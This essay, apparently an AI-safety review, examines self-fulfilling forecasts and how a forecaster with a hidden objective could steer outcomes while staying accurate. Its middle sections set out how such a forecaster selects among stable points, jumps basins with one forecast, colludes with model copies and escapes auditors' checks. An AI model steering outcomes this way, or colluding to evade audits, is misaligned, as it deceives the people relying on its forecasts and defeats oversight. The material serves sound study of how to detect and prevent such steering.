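Rubi and Johannes call a forecaster *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Such a forecaster treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one forecast is best and it gains nothing by steering. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had earlier proposed something similar, a system whose model of the world has no concept of "me".

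Consequence-blindness doesn't necessarily prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecaster might know that a newspaper publishes an AI's predictions without realising that it is that AI. To forecast a bank run, it would have to predict what the AI will publish, which requires predicting what the AI predicts about itself, and so on. It could end this regress at any of the three fixed points. Rubi and Johannes think such a forecaster may still be safer than one that chooses a fixed point to achieve some goal. Two forecasters that know nothing about themselves could also reach a fixed point together if each reacted to the other's predictions.

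One way to avoid the regress is to have the forecaster assume that people will see some simpler forecast instead of its own. In the bank example, if the forecaster assumes that the newspaper will print 30%, its only correct answer is 24.6%. But if the newspaper prints 24.6%, the chance of a run falls to 19.5%, so the published forecast is about 5 percentage points too high. This method keeps the forecaster from choosing among fixed points, but it makes the forecast less accurate, and the designer must decide which simpler forecast to assume.

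The main difficulty is training a forecaster to be consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to make it more likely. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises awareness of consequences. Hiding some forecasts until their outcomes are known, as in proposals for counterfactual oracles, comes closer to producing consequence-blindness but does not guarantee blindness to every kind of influence.

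A more recent design, LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, includes a related property called *consequence invariance*, which means that the effects of using a prediction should never serve as a reward during training. According to a formal safety argument for this approach, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. The argument assumes that such predictors are rare among the models training might start from, and nothing in the training directly encourages them. It addresses only goals that arise within the predictor, so people could still build the predictor into a system that pursues goals.

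### Making forecasters compete

Competition can weaken the incentive to steer even when forecasters are aware of their influence. Treutlein and Hudson considered a market whose forecast is an average of its traders' predictions, weighted by capital, so a trader with 1% of the capital has 1% of the influence on the forecast. In the bank example, that trader's best prediction under the Brier score would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance of a run. If all traders are small, the market forecast will be close to a fixed point, but one large trader can still distort it.

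Hudson's zero-sum scoring rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. It applies to forecasts about the options open to a decision-maker, and it does not require the forecasters to be small. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit treating patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

Suppose the unit uses a single forecast and gives extra care only if the predicted risk of death is above 70%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. Asking for separate forecasts of the risk with and without extra care does not solve the problem. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and a Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster falsely predicts a 91% risk with extra care, the unit withholds that care and the loss falls to 0.09.

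With zero-sum scoring, a second forecaster can gain by exposing the lie. If it correctly predicts that the risk is 20% when patients receive care, and the unit acts on the more favourable forecast, the patients receive care. The honest forecaster's loss is then 0.16 and the dishonest one's is about 0.66, so the honest forecaster gains about 0.5 points from its rival.

Hudson's proof generalises this reasoning. Each forecaster's expected reward is zero in equilibrium. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best.

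1. Suppose a forecaster makes an option look better than the best option really is, and the decision-maker chooses an option on the strength of such a forecast. Another forecaster could report the truth about the chosen option without changing the decision, and would earn a positive reward. This cannot be an equilibrium.
2. Suppose instead that a forecaster makes the best option look worse than it is. Another could tell the truth about it, which would lead the decision-maker to choose it, and would again earn a positive reward.
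3. In every equilibrium, therefore, all the forecasters are honest about the best option and the decision-maker takes it.

Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the guarantee. An ordinary scoring rule is therefore unlikely to produce honest forecasts about decisions by luck.

### What competition changes in practice

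In Hudson's simulation, the models trained without competition learned to steer the decision because the training deliberately counted each forecast's effect on it. The result shows what happens when training rewards this influence, but not how often ordinary training would reward it. The steering reinforced itself because the less accurate a forecast about an option became, the more the model gained by making sure nobody chose that option.

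In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried three ways of correcting them. The first stopped counting the forecast's effect on the decision. The second scored the model against an identical copy of itself, and worked about as well as the first because the two methods change the model in nearly the same way. The third, which worked best, created two slightly different versions of the model by randomly switching off parts of it, then scored them against each other. It reduced steering faster and led to better forecasts and decisions. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version scores better if the decision-maker chooses the option on which the two versions disagree.

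The guarantee covers only the option that the decision-maker takes. Forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about the others, though a rival can exploit a wildly false forecast. The decision-maker could always test an option on which the forecasters disagree, but then even tiny errors would make the choice essentially random. If the decision-maker instead chooses among the acceptable options with some randomness, forecasters have a reason to be honest about all of them.

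The options must also be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what they order. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so about ten rounds of halving would be enough for 1,000 options. But a bank run depends on thousands of depositors who each decide for themselves, and no single decision-maker can list the options and commit to a rule.

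Suppose two newspapers nevertheless use zero-sum Brier scoring for ordinary forecasts of a run, and depositors respond to the average of the two. Neither newspaper gains by exaggerating, but competition still favours one outcome. If one prints 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the chance of a run is 47.6%, so the first wins by about 0.04 points. Every other forecast also loses to 0.1, so 0.1 is the only equilibrium. If the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the only equilibrium would be 0.9. In both cases, a newspaper that moves slightly away from a shared forecast of 0.9 loses, so newspapers that started there and adjusted gradually could stay there.

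Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one forecaster knows more than its rivals about an option, it can expect to beat them on that option, so it gains by steering the decision towards it. Hudson is less concerned about this when both forecasters are versions of the same model, and the simulated models stayed honest despite small disagreements.

Cooperation between forecasters can sometimes help. If the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, all the forecasters may undervalue the best option, because no single one can change the average enough to correct it. Hudson proved that this problem disappears if groups can change their forecasts together, since all but one of the forecasters can then together expose the remaining one's error.

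That result assumes that the forecasters' only objective is to maximize their scores. If two copies of a model both had the objective of making a bank fail, they could give the same false forecast and each receive a reward of zero, the same as if both had told the truth.

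## How a hidden objective could select the outcome

A forecaster may have a goal hidden from its users besides scoring well, such as profiting from a bank's failure. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, the forecaster can choose the one that serves that goal.

A simple model adds the goal to the score. A forecaster that publishes p receives

U(p) = S(p, f(p)) + wH(f(p)),

where S is its expected score, H measures how well the resulting chance serves the other goal, and w is the weight of that goal. In the bank example, let S be the expected Brier loss with its sign reversed. For a forecaster that has bet against the bank, H can simply be the chance of a run, f(p). A weight of 0.1 then makes each run worth a tenth of a point.

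The incentive is the same as with an owner's bonus for each run, except that it appears nowhere in the official scoring rule.

### Free, cheap and costly selection

Suppose the forecaster considers only stable forecasts, so it is always calibrated. Printing 0.9 instead of 0.1 leaves the expected loss at 0.09 and raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. If the forecaster's objective also places weight w on a run, printing 0.9 gains it 0.8w, so any positive weight is enough to make it choose 0.9. A forecaster whose objective includes protecting depositors can choose 0.1 with the same expected loss.

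If the stable points have slightly different losses, a forecaster may have to accept a higher loss to select the outcome its objective favors. Suppose the highest stable point were at 0.89 instead of 0.9. Its loss would be 0.0979, which is 0.0079 more than the loss at 0.1. A forecaster whose objective favored runs would still choose 0.89 if that objective valued each run at more than 0.01 points.

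Choosing the middle stable point loses much more score. A newspaper might sell more copies when a bank's fate is uncertain, so that H is f(1 − f), which is 0.24 at the forecast of 0.6 and 0.09 at the other two. The newspaper gains 0.15w by choosing 0.6 but loses 0.15 points of score, so it benefits only if w is above 1.

An auditor could look for this extra loss by comparing the average loss in two cities, one with the selected forecast and one with a forecast of 0.1. The last column gives the number of banks each city would need for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

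| Selected forecast | Extra Brier loss | Weight needed | Banks needed in each city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Any positive weight | No number is enough |
| 0.89 | 0.0079 | 0.01 | About 7,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1 | About 12 |

The auditor needs the second city even when the forecast has a high loss. A forecast of 0.6 is stable, so its loss looks high only when compared with the loss in a city where people read a different forecast.

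If a forecaster will also publish unstable forecasts, selecting the outcome can mean giving up a little accuracy. Under the Brier loss, accuracy alone favours forecasting a run with certainty, so a hidden objective that favours runs would change nothing. A hidden objective to prevent runs would need to be almost as strong as the 0.03-point bonus for each surviving bank to change the forecast.

### Calibrated forecasts that serve the forecaster

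A hidden goal can also affect how much a forecaster reveals. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster whose payoff depends on what its audience does. In the model, forecasts affect the audience's decisions but not the events being forecast, and the audience trusts the forecaster as long as it passes a calibration test.

They proved that a forecaster who knows the true chances can stay calibrated while giving the same averaged forecast for cases it can tell apart. For example, suppose half of all assets have a 70% chance of gaining value and half have a 40% chance, and an investor buys whenever the forecast is at least 50%. An analyst who reports the true chances sells half the assets, while one who always says 55% is also calibrated and sells all of them. Always saying 55% raises the average Brier loss by 0.0225, but an auditor who cannot distinguish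 the two kinds of asset cannot tell that better forecasts were possible.

Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts, but whose users spend less time on the site once they get a precise answer. The platform's best strategy can be to send coarse forecasts. Their main result assumes a heavy enough penalty for failing the test, because otherwise the forecaster might prefer to fail it.

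### Why it matters that the goal is hidden

People who know about a forecaster's other goal can allow for it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analysed a model that also combines a score with an outside payoff. Two traders forecast an event in turn, and each receives a logarithmic score for improving the market's forecast. The first trader also earns more if the final forecast is high. For example, a drug company might trade in a market that forecasts flu levels, where a public health agency uses the forecast to decide how much vaccine to buy.

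Suppose the company's evidence supports a 30% chance of widespread flu, but stronger evidence would have supported 60%. Falsely reporting 60% lowers its expected score by about 0.18 points. If the second trader believes the report, the company gains from lying whenever it values the higher final forecast more than the lost points.

A second trader who knows about the vaccine profits will discount a report of 60%. But a company that has the stronger evidence can prove it with a report too high to be worth making on weaker evidence. If convincing the second trader is worth 0.5 points whether the company's evidence is stronger or weaker, that report is about 77%. The second trader can then work out what the company knows, and the final forecast is accurate even though the company's own report was not.

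This no longer holds if the second trader is unsure whether the company has an outside incentive. Chen and colleagues proved that when the incentive is large enough, some information is always lost, because a company that has the incentive gains by pretending it does not.

### Moving between basins with one forecast

A forecaster that controls every edition of the newspaper can switch from 0.1 to 0.9 directly, and the new forecast comes true at once. If it controls only one edition, it can still reach 0.9 eventually by publishing a forecast within the basin of attraction of 0.9, because ordinary retraining will then move later forecasts to that point.

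Suppose the newspaper has been printing 0.1, and one edition prints 0.61. The chance of a run becomes

0.61 − 1.5 × 0.51 × 0.01 × (−0.29) ≈ 0.612.

The forecast is wrong by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the newspaper retrains on the latest outcomes, its forecasts climb to 0.9, as they do from any starting forecast above 0.6. Each later forecast is an honest fit to the data, and none misses the true chance by more than 2.2 percentage points.

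The move has other visible effects. The published figure jumps by 51 points in one edition, and on the old records the new forecast has a loss of 0.35 instead of 0.09. After publication the loss is about 0.24 and takes more than 20 rounds to fall back to nearly 0.09. Someone who tracked the newspaper's average loss would see that something had changed, although each forecast would look accurate for its own round.

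A forecast of 0.61 is also barely high enough. If the newspaper estimates the run rate from 100 banks, its next forecast will be 0.6 or lower more than 40% of the time. Printing 0.7 would be safer for the forecaster, because the next forecast would then be that low less than 1% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 is still fairly accurate, since the chance of a run after it is 71.8%.

The method also depends on how the newspaper retrains. If it had ten equally sized rounds of data, nine with a run rate of 10% and one with 61.2%, refitting to all of them would give a forecast of about 15%. Its forecasts would then drift back to 10%.

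A forecaster that optimized only the score of each forecast would have no reason to print 0.61 to benefit later editions. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor *myopic* if it makes the best prediction it can each time, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. Moving between basins for a later benefit therefore requires a goal that extends beyond the current forecast.

### How many outcomes it takes to notice

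An auditor who has only the newspaper's records can look for a gap between the forecasts and the rate of runs. With n outcomes, the standard error of the observed rate is √(f(1 − f)/n). Setting the gap |p − f| equal to two standard errors gives

n = 4f(1 − f)/(p − f)².

At a forecast of 0.3, the true chance is 0.246 and the gap is 0.054, so n is about 250.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Outcomes needed |
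|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 1,700 |
| 0.61 | 0.612 | 193,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 2,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | 1,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | No number is enough |

These numbers are optimistic. With 250 outcomes at a forecast of 0.3, the auditor would miss the gap about half the time because of random variation, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The outcomes must also come from similar banks that received the same forecast. Even then, a clear gap would show only that the forecast was wrong, which could equally be an honest mistake.

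Limiting how fast forecasts can change would make steering easier to detect. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham considered a trader who wants only to raise the forecast, even at a loss. In equilibrium, this trader pretends to have some of the most favourable evidence. Huang and Shoham proposed limiting how far a single trade can move the price.

With a similar limit of 5 percentage points per edition, the newspaper's forecaster would need at least eleven forecasts to get from 0.1 to above 0.6. With 100 banks per edition, the first ten forecasts would predict a total of 375 runs, but only about 341 would happen on average, a gap of 2.4 standard errors. A single jump to 0.61 would leave almost no gap.

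### Where the goal may sit

A trained model could itself have the hidden objective, because training a model to predict does not by itself determine what it aims at. Hubinger and colleagues list many possibilities for what a large language model could be, including a collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that maximises long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden objectives, but a model that chose between stable outcomes would also need to predict how people would react to its forecasts.

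The goal could instead belong to the company that operates the model. The company might test several accurate versions and keep the one that earns the most, or choose the forecast from which retraining starts. Every version could then be an honest forecaster with no goal of its own, and examining the model alone would not reveal the company's goal.

Such a goal need not be harmful. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011), a rating agency tries to rate firms accurately, but its ratings affect the interest that firms pay. High ratings reduce defaults by keeping interest low, and low ratings do the opposite, so either can be accurate. If the agency collects a small fee from the firms it rates, it benefits from their survival, so it chooses the high ratings.

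In Manso's main numerical example, bankruptcy costs are about 10% of the firm's asset value with low ratings and close to zero with high ones. The fee must be small compared with the agency's concern for its reputation, or it would distort the ratings. These results come from a mathematical model. The fee in the model is public, but a secret payment of the same size would give the agency the same preference.

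Finally, selection for accuracy or popularity can favour an outcome that is not the objective of any person or model. Suppose newspapers in some cities print 0.1, newspapers in other cities print 0.9, and the two groups start with equal numbers of readers. If alarming forecasts increase a newspaper's readership by 1% a month relative to the others, the alarming newspapers would have 3.3 times as many readers after ten years. Selection for accuracy would not slow this down, because both kinds of newspaper have the same loss.

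### What selection requires

The bank's response function is invented, so the calculations show what is possible, not how often it happens. Experiments have demonstrated parts of this mechanism separately. Krueger and colleagues showed in simulations that selection can favour learners that exploit their influence. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) found that ratings strongly affected investors in laboratory investment games, mainly by changing their beliefs about other investors. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) showed that the effect of deliberately moving a market's forecast can last for months. None of these experiments tested whether a forecaster with a hidden goal could choose between stable outcomes in a real institution.

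A forecaster can make such a choice deliberately only if it knows the response function, at least roughly. A newspaper that has only printed 0.1 has no record of what would follow 0.9. If it printed 0.9 and depositors ignored the forecast, runs would still happen at 10% of banks, and a handful of outcomes would expose the error. A selection process doesn't need this knowledge, because it can try different forecasts and keep whatever works.

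The audience also has to act on the forecasts, and in the bank example even a small loss of influence matters. Suppose that depositors at 4% of banks never see the newspaper, and the chance of a run at those banks is always 10%. The overall rate of runs after a forecast p is then 0.96f(p) + 0.004, and the only stable forecast is 0.1. Retraining would slowly bring a newspaper that had been printing 0.9 down to 0.1. Such a small change removes the two higher stable points because the curve rises only slightly above the diagonal between 0.6 and 0.9, and a steeper response would make them more robust.

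If there is only one stable point, a hidden goal can still distort the forecast, but the distortion is visible. When the goal is to make the event happen, the best report under the Brier score satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(2p − 1 + w)/2,

unless it is 0 or 1. For example, if f(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, the only stable forecast is 50%, and a forecaster without a hidden goal would publish it. With a weight of 0.6, the forecaster publishes 60%, and the true chance is 52%. It has raised the chance of the event by 2 points at the price of an 8-point error, which an auditor could detect with about 160 outcomes. In the bank example, the forecaster can raise the chance of a run by 80 points with no error at all.

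The forecaster must also be able to move to a second stable point. If an editor rejects any forecast that fits the old records badly, the forecaster cannot jump from 0.1 to 0.9, even though either forecast would come true if published.

### Whether rival forecasters undo the effect

A rival that follows the data can help a forecaster steer the outcome. Suppose depositors respond to the average of two newspapers' forecasts. The first prints 90% in every edition because it wants runs, and the second starts at 10% and retrains on the outcomes. The average is 50%, so 47.6% of banks have a run. The second newspaper then prints 47.6%, which raises the rate to about 70%, and it eventually reaches 90% as well. To prevent this, it would have to keep printing a low number that did not match the outcomes.

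Competition works better when people can avoid a forecaster's influence by leaving. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model of digital platforms in which outside options reduce a firm's power to steer its users, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have no such power. But a depositor can't escape a newspaper's influence just by no longer reading it, because the depositor's bank still fails if other readers cause a run.

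A prediction market with only small traders gives forecasts close to a fixed point. But the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues assumes traders care only about their scores, and it does not determine which stable point the market will reach.

A modest group of traders with a shared goal could decide the outcome. Suppose traders with a fixed share of the capital always predict a run with probability 1, and everyone else predicts the rate of runs that followed the last market forecast. The market's first forecast gives a run a probability of 0.1.

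- If the group has 5% of the capital, runs rise from 10% to about 16% and stay there.
- If it has 8%, the low stable point disappears. The other traders raise their predictions a little each round, and the market forecast passes 60% after about 40 rounds. It settles near 92%, and 91% of banks have a run.

The final forecast is accurate to within a point, and most of the traders have only followed the evidence. But in a real market, the group would lose money for many rounds and might run out of capital before the others caught up.

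In a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi measured how quickly other traders correct a push. Traders on Manifold bet with a currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In randomly chosen markets, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets that raised or lowered the forecast by 5 points, creating a 10-point gap between the two groups. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so the other traders had undone less than half of the push in two months.

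Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, more activity, or a question that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the experiment excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. The experiment tested whether the forecasts stayed changed, but not whether this affected the events being forecast.

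In Manso's model, competition between rating agencies can select the worst outcome. The effect of adding a second agency depends on how lenders combine the two ratings. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, only the equilibrium with the fewest defaults survives, and if it depends on the lower rating, only the one with the most defaults does. If it depends on an average, then under some conditions the firm defaults immediately in the only remaining equilibrium.

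## How much accuracy should change our confidence in a forecaster

Suppose an auditor is 90% confident that the newspaper's forecaster is honest and is not steering the outcome. The auditor then checks a long series of forecasts and finds that they match the outcomes. There is an argument for raising that confidence only slightly:

1. At a stable point, forecasts match the outcomes that follow them.
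2. An honest forecaster can reach a stable point, and so can a forecaster that steers.
3. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only as far as it is more probable under the first than under the second.
4. Accuracy at a stable point is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because it is almost as probable if the forecaster steers.

As an invented example, suppose an honest forecaster would pass the auditor's check with probability 0.95, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes fails by bad luck. A steering forecaster would pass with probability 0.90, because a few have goals that only a false forecast would serve. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the auditor starts out 90% confident that the forecaster is honest, a pass multiplies the odds on honesty by this ratio, from 9 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, which raises confidence to about 90.5%. An auditor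 who started at 50% would end at about 51%.

More checks of the same kind add little. If 50 checks were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 15, which would be substantial evidence. But a steering forecaster that has settled at a stable point will pass the later checks as often as an honest one, so almost all the evidence comes from the first check.

### Exceptions to the first two premises

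For a single probability under a strictly proper score, the first premise is true by definition, but it can be false for other kinds of stability. A mixture of models can be stable even when every forecast in it is very inaccurate, and retraining with a penalty on large forecasts can converge to a forecast of half the true value. In either case, the forecaster would fail the auditor's check, whatever its objective.

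The second premise requires that an honest forecaster could reach a stable point, and retraining is one way it could. Oesterheld and colleagues describe another, in which a forecaster tries to match its forecast to its beliefs while its beliefs keep changing in response to the forecast. They model this as a game between the forecast and the belief, and its only equilibria are fixed points. The forecaster can reach a fixed point without preferring one outcome to another, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches.

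Not all steering forecasters end up at a stable point. A newspaper that steered only to improve its Brier score would forecast every bank run as certain, and the first bank to survive would prove it wrong. Accuracy therefore helps rule out that kind of forecaster, but it does little to rule out one that considers only stable forecasts and picks the one it prefers.

A steering forecaster can even be more accurate than an honest one. An honest newspaper that is still learning might print 30% when the chance of a run is 24.6%. A forecaster that knows depositors well enough to steer them could print a stable forecast from the first day. If the honest forecaster passed the check with probability 0.90 and the steering one with probability 0.95, a pass would lower the auditor's confidence that the forecaster is honest from 90% to about 89.5%.

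### Reflexive predictions and the testing of theories

Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty when they asked whether a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. They call a prediction reflexive if making it affects the outcome. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace the idea to John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. Karl Popper later named it the "Oedipus effect". Palacio-Vera writes that Popper, Richard Henshel and others worried that self-fulfilling expectations can confirm a false prediction and self-defeating ones can falsify a correct one.

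By the 1970s most philosophers thought the problem of reflexive predictions was minor or easy to avoid. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, blamed this on too narrow a definition, which counted a prediction as reflexive only if publishing it was enough to make it come true or fail. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith is more than 99.9% likely to win. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who is then more than 99.9% likely to win. The announcement reverses the odds, but the narrow definition doesn't count the prediction as reflexive because Smith could still win all ten coin tosses.

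Kopec's broader definition covers any prediction whose publication changes the probability of the event. If publication makes the event certain, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the event is no evidence for the theory. When publication has a weaker effect, the ratio can rise or fall. Kopec shows this with three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and predicts that X will win.

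| Effect of announcing the prediction | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A votes first and openly; if A chooses Y, B and C choose X | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A votes first and openly; if A chooses X, B and C do too | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the third row, a correct prediction is evidence *against* the hypothesis that produced it. In the last row, publishing the prediction makes its success stronger evidence than it would have been in private. How strongly a success supports the hypothesis therefore depends on how people would have reacted if the hypothesis had been false, not only on whether the prediction is self-fulfilling.

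Kopec's method applies to predictions that are either true or false. Kopec expected similar problems for published probabilities, but thought a solution would have to involve scoring rules such as the Brier score. The auditor's calculation avoids this difficulty because its observation, "the forecaster passed the check", is either true or false.

These likelihood ratios depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, proposes comparing a theory's predictions over time instead. On this account, a theory is self-fulfilling if its earlier prediction of a quantity was false, its later prediction of the same quantity was true, people believed the later prediction, and their reaction was enough to make it true. If the newspaper had printed 90% for years while hardly anyone read it, and runs had followed at only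 10% of banks, a later match at 90% would look self-fulfilling. But an auditor may have no records from such a period, and banks may have changed in the meantime. The comparison would also show only that the forecast had influence, not why the newspaper printed it.

### Accuracy as evidence of competence

It might seem that accuracy at least shows that a forecaster knows its subject. King and Mertens give a counterexample about predictive policing, in which software predicts where crime will be high. Because of a bug, the software's predictions are essentially random, and police captains use them in different ways:

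- Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more crime there, so the predictions appear correct.
- Captain Rotation sends different officers to those areas each day but doesn't change the number of patrols. The predictions turn out to be wrong, and she starts looking for the fault.
- Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from those areas to reduce their stress. Little crime is recorded there, so she also learns that something is wrong.

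All three receive equally bad predictions, but the one whose decisions make the predictions come true gets no warning. King and Mertens call this an error without an error signal.

Something similar happened in a real school, in an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. They told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils as about to "bloom". They had actually chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the children, at random. Eight months later those pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects. Biggs describes a medical case in which an operation for angina (chest pain from the heart) at first seemed to relieve pain impressively. Trials of sham surgery later showed that the operation had no physical benefit and that patients' expectations had produced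 the relief.

The bank example shows roughly how much evidence is lost. Suppose a forecast counts as accurate if it is within 5 percentage points of the true chance of a run. A competent forecaster always passes, but about 84% of forecasts drawn uniformly at random also pass, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. An auditor's confidence that the forecaster is competent would rise from 50% to 54%. If depositors ignored the newspaper and the chance of a run stayed at 10%, only a tenth of random forecasts would pass. The ratio would then be 10, and the auditor's confidence would rise from 50% to 91%.

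King and Mertens also describe how a misleading record can reinforce itself. After a month of apparent success, Captain Deployment trusts the software more and relies on it more heavily, which makes its next predictions more likely to come true. They call this a credibility feedback loop and point out that it can strengthen her original reason for trusting the predictions, even if that reason was a prejudice. If the developers retrain the software on her crime figures, the content of the predictions changes too. Comparing predictions with outcomes looks like careful quality control, and it may be the only check available when nobody understands why a system makes its predictions.

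### Goals that require false forecasts

Accuracy is strong evidence against a goal that the forecaster could achieve only by being wrong. Suppose a navigation service secretly profits from traffic jams, and the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8p when it announces p. The service can raise the chance above 50% only by announcing a figure below 50%. For example, announcing 10% makes the chance 82%.

If such a service passed an accuracy check with probability 0.05 and an honest one with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio would be 19. A pass would then raise an auditor's confidence that the service was honest from 90% to 99.4%. In the bank example, by contrast, a forecaster that profits from runs can publish a forecast of 90% and be right.

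The auditor has to ask which goals would be worth pursuing for the forecaster and whether they conflict with accuracy. The answer depends on the response function, so two forecasters with the same record can deserve very different degrees of trust.

### When there is only one stable point

If a forecast's influence is weak enough for the uniqueness theorem to apply, a forecaster that stays at the stable point cannot choose a different accurate forecast. A good record then shows that the forecaster's preferences, whatever they are, have not distorted this forecast much.

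An accurate record doesn't show that a forecaster's preferences are good. If only one forecast could come true, a forecaster that wanted bank runs would have to publish the same number as an honest one to remain accurate. Its record would give little reason to trust it later with a bank whose depositors reacted more strongly to forecasts, where it could choose between 10% and 90% and be accurate either way.

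A single stable point can also be bad, as in the game where the only self-fulfilling forecast is that nobody will cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest that people could try to use a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a unique and *desirable* one. To do this, people would need to know a good deal about the response function in advance.

### When forecasts have little influence

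A weather forecast does not affect whether it rains, so a forecaster who exaggerated the chance of rain to sell umbrellas would become less accurate. A good record is therefore evidence against that kind of dishonesty. The argument from stable points does not apply here, because the forecaster cannot make a different forecast come true.

However, even when an event seems beyond a forecaster's control, the record of it may depend on the forecast. King and Mertens distinguish cases where a prediction changes the thing it is about from cases where it changes only how people measure that thing. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and marks the pupil's essay generously, the forecast comes true although the pupil wrote the same essay they would have written anyway. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key leaves little room for this. In the policing example, extra patrols may raise the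 number of recorded crimes without changing how people behave.

A forecast can also influence decisions without influencing the event, as with the analyst who stays calibrated while hiding the difference between two kinds of asset. Accuracy is then weak evidence of good intentions for a different reason, which is that a forecaster can steer decisions by withholding information and still be accurate.

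### Harmful outcomes are weak evidence of bad intentions

The argument also implies that it is unfair to suspect a forecaster only because bad outcomes are common where its forecasts settle. A newspaper whose forecast has settled at 90% will see nine times as many runs as one whose forecast has settled at 10%, but it may have reached 90% through honest retraining.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecaster wants runs and would certainly print 90%, and a 90% chance that it is honest. If an honest forecaster is equally likely to start at any number from 0% to 100%, it has a 40% chance of starting above 60% and so settling at 90%. A settled forecast of 90% therefore multiplies the odds of a bad objective by 2.5, which raises the auditor's probability from 10% to about 22%. This is a larger change than accuracy alone produced, but honesty is still more likely.

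This result depends on the starting point. If the newspaper began forecasting just after a wave of bank failures, an honest forecaster would almost certainly have started above 60%, and the outcome would be almost no evidence about the newspaper's aims. If it began in a quiet period with forecasts near 10%, honest retraining would hardly ever have reached 90%. Something else must then have pushed the forecast up, though it could have been a misprint.

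The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. A settled forecast of 10% could come from an honest newspaper that started below 60%, or from a newspaper whose owner holds shares in the bank.

In medicine, people with good intentions can cause harm through accurate predictions, as in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues. Poor accuracy is just as ambiguous, because a model can lose accuracy either because it doesn't suit new patients or because it helps doctors prevent the outcomes it predicted.

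### Whether a neutral forecast exists

In the calculations so far, we compared an honest forecaster with one that steers, and assumed we knew what the honest one would print. With three stable points we don't know, because a newspaper that wants to be accurate must print 10%, 60% or 90%, and each choice leads to a different number of runs.

Palacio-Vera's model shows why a forecaster may be unable to report what would have happened without its forecast. The model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers choosing a road. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the public forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even though no correct private one does. People's expectations determine the outcome, so there may be no settled fact for the forecaster to report before it publishes.

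Even if there is a fact about how many banks would have runs without a forecast, reporting it affects how many do. Suppose runs would occur at 20% of banks if the newspaper printed nothing. If it prints 20%, the rate falls to 15.8%, and retraining then lowers the forecast to 10%. If runs would otherwise occur at 65% of banks, printing 65% raises the rate to 66%, and retraining then raises the forecast to 90%. Printing nothing has consequences too, because depositors will then rely on rumours or other newspapers.

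A forecaster can still be neutral in its *reasons* by following a rule that ignores which outcome is better. It could start from the rate without publication, keep the last edition's figure, or toss a coin between 10% and 90%. All of these rules would be strictly honest. But few depositors would prefer a newspaper that tossed the coin to one that deliberately chose 10%, even though only the second would be steering the outcome. Strict honesty and a benign objective can therefore lead to different forecasts.

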